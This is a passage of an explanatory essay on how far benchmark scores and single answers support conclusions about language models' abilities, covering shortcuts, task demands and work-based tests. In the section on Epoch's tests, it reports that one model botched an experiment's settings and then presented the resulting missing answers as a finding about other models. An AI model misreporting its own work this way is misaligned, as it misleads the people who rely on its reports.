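The prediction in line 5 can come true even if premise 2 is false. For example, the pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals could keep working in the hospitals that supplied its training data. Its test score supports the narrower prediction that it will do well on cases containing the same clues.

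### How much a pass should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on premise 2. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that 100 of 200 models have some concept, and 95 of those pass a test of it. If 5 of the other 100 also pass, then 95 of the 100 passes come from models with the concept. If the test contains a shortcut and 50 of the others pass, the figure is 95 out of 145. Written as probabilities, with a prior of 0.5:

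P(concept | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

P(concept | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.66

Models that have the concept do equally well in both cases. Only the pass rate of models without it differs, and a reader can't infer that rate from a high score.

Someone who suspects a shortcut might give a second test to the models that passed the first. The next table shows how much this helps, assuming that models with the concept also pass the second test 95% of the time.

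| Second test | Have the concept and pass both | Lack it and pass both | Probability of having the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shortcut works | about 90 | 50 | 0.64 |
| An unrelated shortcut works for half of those without the concept | about 90 | 25 | 0.78 |
| No shortcut works, and 5% of those without the concept pass | about 90 | 2.5 | 0.97 |

Passing another test that the same shortcut can solve is no further evidence that a model has the concept. It even slightly lowers the probability that the model has it, because a few models with the concept fail the second test, while all the models that use the shortcut pass again.

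It is hard in practice to find out how often systems without the concept pass. Teachers know this roughly for pupils because they have seen many of them, but nobody has a supply of language models known to lack a given concept. The nearest substitute is a system built to lack it, such as a classifier that never sees a test item's premise, or the random forest that scored 87% on causal reasoning questions. If such a system passes, premise 2 is false for that test, but its failure wouldn't prove premise 2 true.

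### What benchmark makers report

Few benchmark makers give readers enough information to judge premise 2. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed the set with a keyword search and a language model, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

Of these papers, 78.2% define the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks have a widely accepted definition. This matters for premise 2 because researchers who disagree about what "reasoning" is will also disagree about which systems lack it.

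Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% give some evidence that their benchmark measures the intended ability, but the reviewers counted even papers that merely suggested their design captured what users want. Only 32.4% compare models with people, and 16.0% use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, so most scores also come from conditions that differ from those in which people will use the model.

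These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences. A benchmark may still be valid even if its makers offer no evidence that it is.

A score can be good evidence for one claim about a model and poor evidence for another. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people interpret it as a measure of logical reasoning. They also discuss AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

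### What people conclude from a single answer

Many users never look at a benchmark and instead ask a model a few questions, then decide from its answers what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example of how this can go wrong. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will naturally trust it with single-variable ones too. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong. The first model can do less, but it makes no mistakes because it is used only for arithmetic.

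To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants in an online survey how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these responses, with questions drawn from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people left their estimate unchanged. Their revisions were fairly predictable. A version of BERT trained on the responses could tell pairs that changed people's minds from pairs that didn't with an AUC of 0.81, meaning it would rank a random pair of the first kind above a random pair of the second kind 81% of the time. It predicted more revisions after wrong answers than after right ones.

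People's conclusions can be predictable and still be wrong. Llama-2 70B worked out which position a soccer player ended up in after several swaps. This made people more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

The researchers then scored eight models on how well BERT's estimates of people's confidence matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally, but lowest (0.379) when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who would use a model only if 99% sure of it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are serious, because people become overconfident in them.

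The evidence for the last part is thin. At the stricter setting, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and with 500 sampled pairs of questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Each score at this setting is almost entirely one minus people's average confidence in the wrong answers, so that confidence was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. Although GPT-4 failed less often, people apparently had no better idea of where it would fail than they did for Alpaca.

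Participants saw only one answer, from an unnamed model, and people may have become better judges since 2024. Still, the experiment suggests that ordinary users, like examiners who rely on keystones, assume they can infer the rest from a few answers.

### Failures that hide an ability

Similar arithmetic applies to a failed test. In the illustrative example without a shortcut, 100 models fail, and 5 of them have the concept. If the test's format makes half of the models with the concept fail, there are 145 failures, and 50 of them (34%) come from models with the concept. A pass is still strong evidence, because 50 of the 55 models that pass have the concept.

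Child psychologists call such obstacles "task demands". A child may fail a test of some ability by misunderstanding the question or forgetting part of it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities in open models. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the demanding version, a model had to write the answer. In the less demanding version, it only had to assign a higher probability to $1.50 than to $3.

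They made the same kind of comparison with tests of number patterns, of predicting the last word of a passage and of recognising grammatical sentences. In all four areas, models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence of inability for a small model than for a large one.

Hu and Frank describe a test with fewer demands as purer rather than easier. That is true only if the less demanding format doesn't add clues of its own, as multiple-choice options often do, a risk they acknowledge. If a model scores higher in that format, the format may have removed an obstacle or added a shortcut, and a researcher comparing the two formats has to consider both explanations.

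### The dispute over competence

Researchers who doubt high scores and those who doubt low ones both appeal to the distinction between performance and competence. Firestone argues in a 2020 paper, cited by Van Duijn and colleagues, that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues applied it to successes in their study of grid puzzles, and Hu and Frank apply it to failures.

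These arguments are mostly compatible. Mitchell is concerned with how often systems pass a test without having the concept, while Hu and Frank are concerned with how often systems fail despite having it. These two rates are separate terms in Bayes' rule, and both can be high in a badly designed test.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues had found that models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy. Lewis and Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet, and the models' scores fell, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models did badly without tools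 such as a Python interpreter. People also had to keep track of positions, but they could look back at the list.

The reply is plausible, but it needs separate evidence because a defender can blame almost any failure on a side skill. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills in isolation, which would help here. If models that can count positions in a shuffled alphabet solve the puzzles and models that can't fail, counting was probably the obstacle. If models that can count them still fail, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely.

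Unequal test conditions can also create a false difference between people and models. In a study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how generally it works, and they call dismissing a method because it isn't the human one "mechanistic chauvinism". Their objection is fair, but it doesn't excuse shortcuts. Picking out cells by "the largest non-zero colour" is a bad rule because it stops working when someone renumbers the colours, and it would be just as bad if people used it.

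People can also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for this habit of comparing other minds with an inflated idea of the human mind. For example, researchers had called the changes to the false-belief stories trivial before anyone found that people failed half of the altered stories.

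Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, respond to the broader argument that language models can't think or understand because they are "just next-token predictors". They point out that one could equally call humans "just next-child producers". Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, and this simple criterion produced complicated minds. They add that most current models also go through other kinds of training, so the description is often incomplete.

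In Bayesian terms, the dismissal amounts to starting from a very low prior. With a prior of 1%, a pass on the illustrative test without a shortcut raises the probability only to 16%, and with a prior of zero no result can raise it. Hussain and colleagues are right that such a prior needs an argument. But they explicitly exempt research on models' specific weaknesses from their criticism, and that includes the evidence on shortcuts. Someone can reject the slogan about next-token prediction and still think that a particular test is easy to pass without the concept.

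### A tie on one index and a gap at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. It also tests models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

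The work score is the share of Epoch's requirements that a model's output satisfies. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that a score of 65% is still a failed task, which a manager would reject or send back. The previous versions of the two models both averaged 65% in October.

Shortcuts could explain why models that tied on the index performed differently at work. If one model's benchmark scores depend more on clues in the questions, its performance should drop more when the clues are gone. Hong and colleagues mention a related possibility, that developers sometimes train models towards the benchmarks. They also note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. In their October tests, models did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work that required judgement, such as designing a graphic in Epoch's style.

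An index can also hide ordinary differences in ability between models with similar averages. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, although they found it weak at software engineering. Its rank therefore depends on which tasks are included, and would do so even if no model used shortcuts.

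Researchers could find out how much shortcuts contribute by altering the benchmarks behind the index so that known clues no longer help. If GPT-6.2 Astra then fell well behind Fable 5.2, shortcuts would be a good explanation for the gap.

In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra treated other models' poor performance as evidence about their competence. While running a small experiment on these models, it set their output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

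### A proof without an answer key

Some achievements cannot rely on the kind of cues found in benchmarks. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result.

The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. It gives a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and asks whether all of them can hold at once. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method could do fundamentally better, in the sense that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Apart from a much smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm needs at most

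2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c one might choose. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is still about 0.97 for a million variables.

OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. It also has a Lean proof.

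No answer key existed for the models to exploit. Computer scientists had built many other results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, so a model that repeated this assumption would have been wrong. A proof that merely looked right would also have failed, because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. In the terms of the earlier example, the pass rate for wrong answers is practically zero. Even if a model found the proof partly by trial and error, the proof is as good as one that a mathematician planned from the start.

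The result shows that these systems can produce an original and important proof, but not how often they fail on problems of similar difficulty, and companies naturally publish their successes. Epoch's tests come closer to measuring how reliably a model does a given kind of work. One success is enough for a mathematician who wants a single proof and can check it by computer, but a hospital that wants to use a model on every patient needs to know how often it is right, and usually has no comparable way to check its answers.
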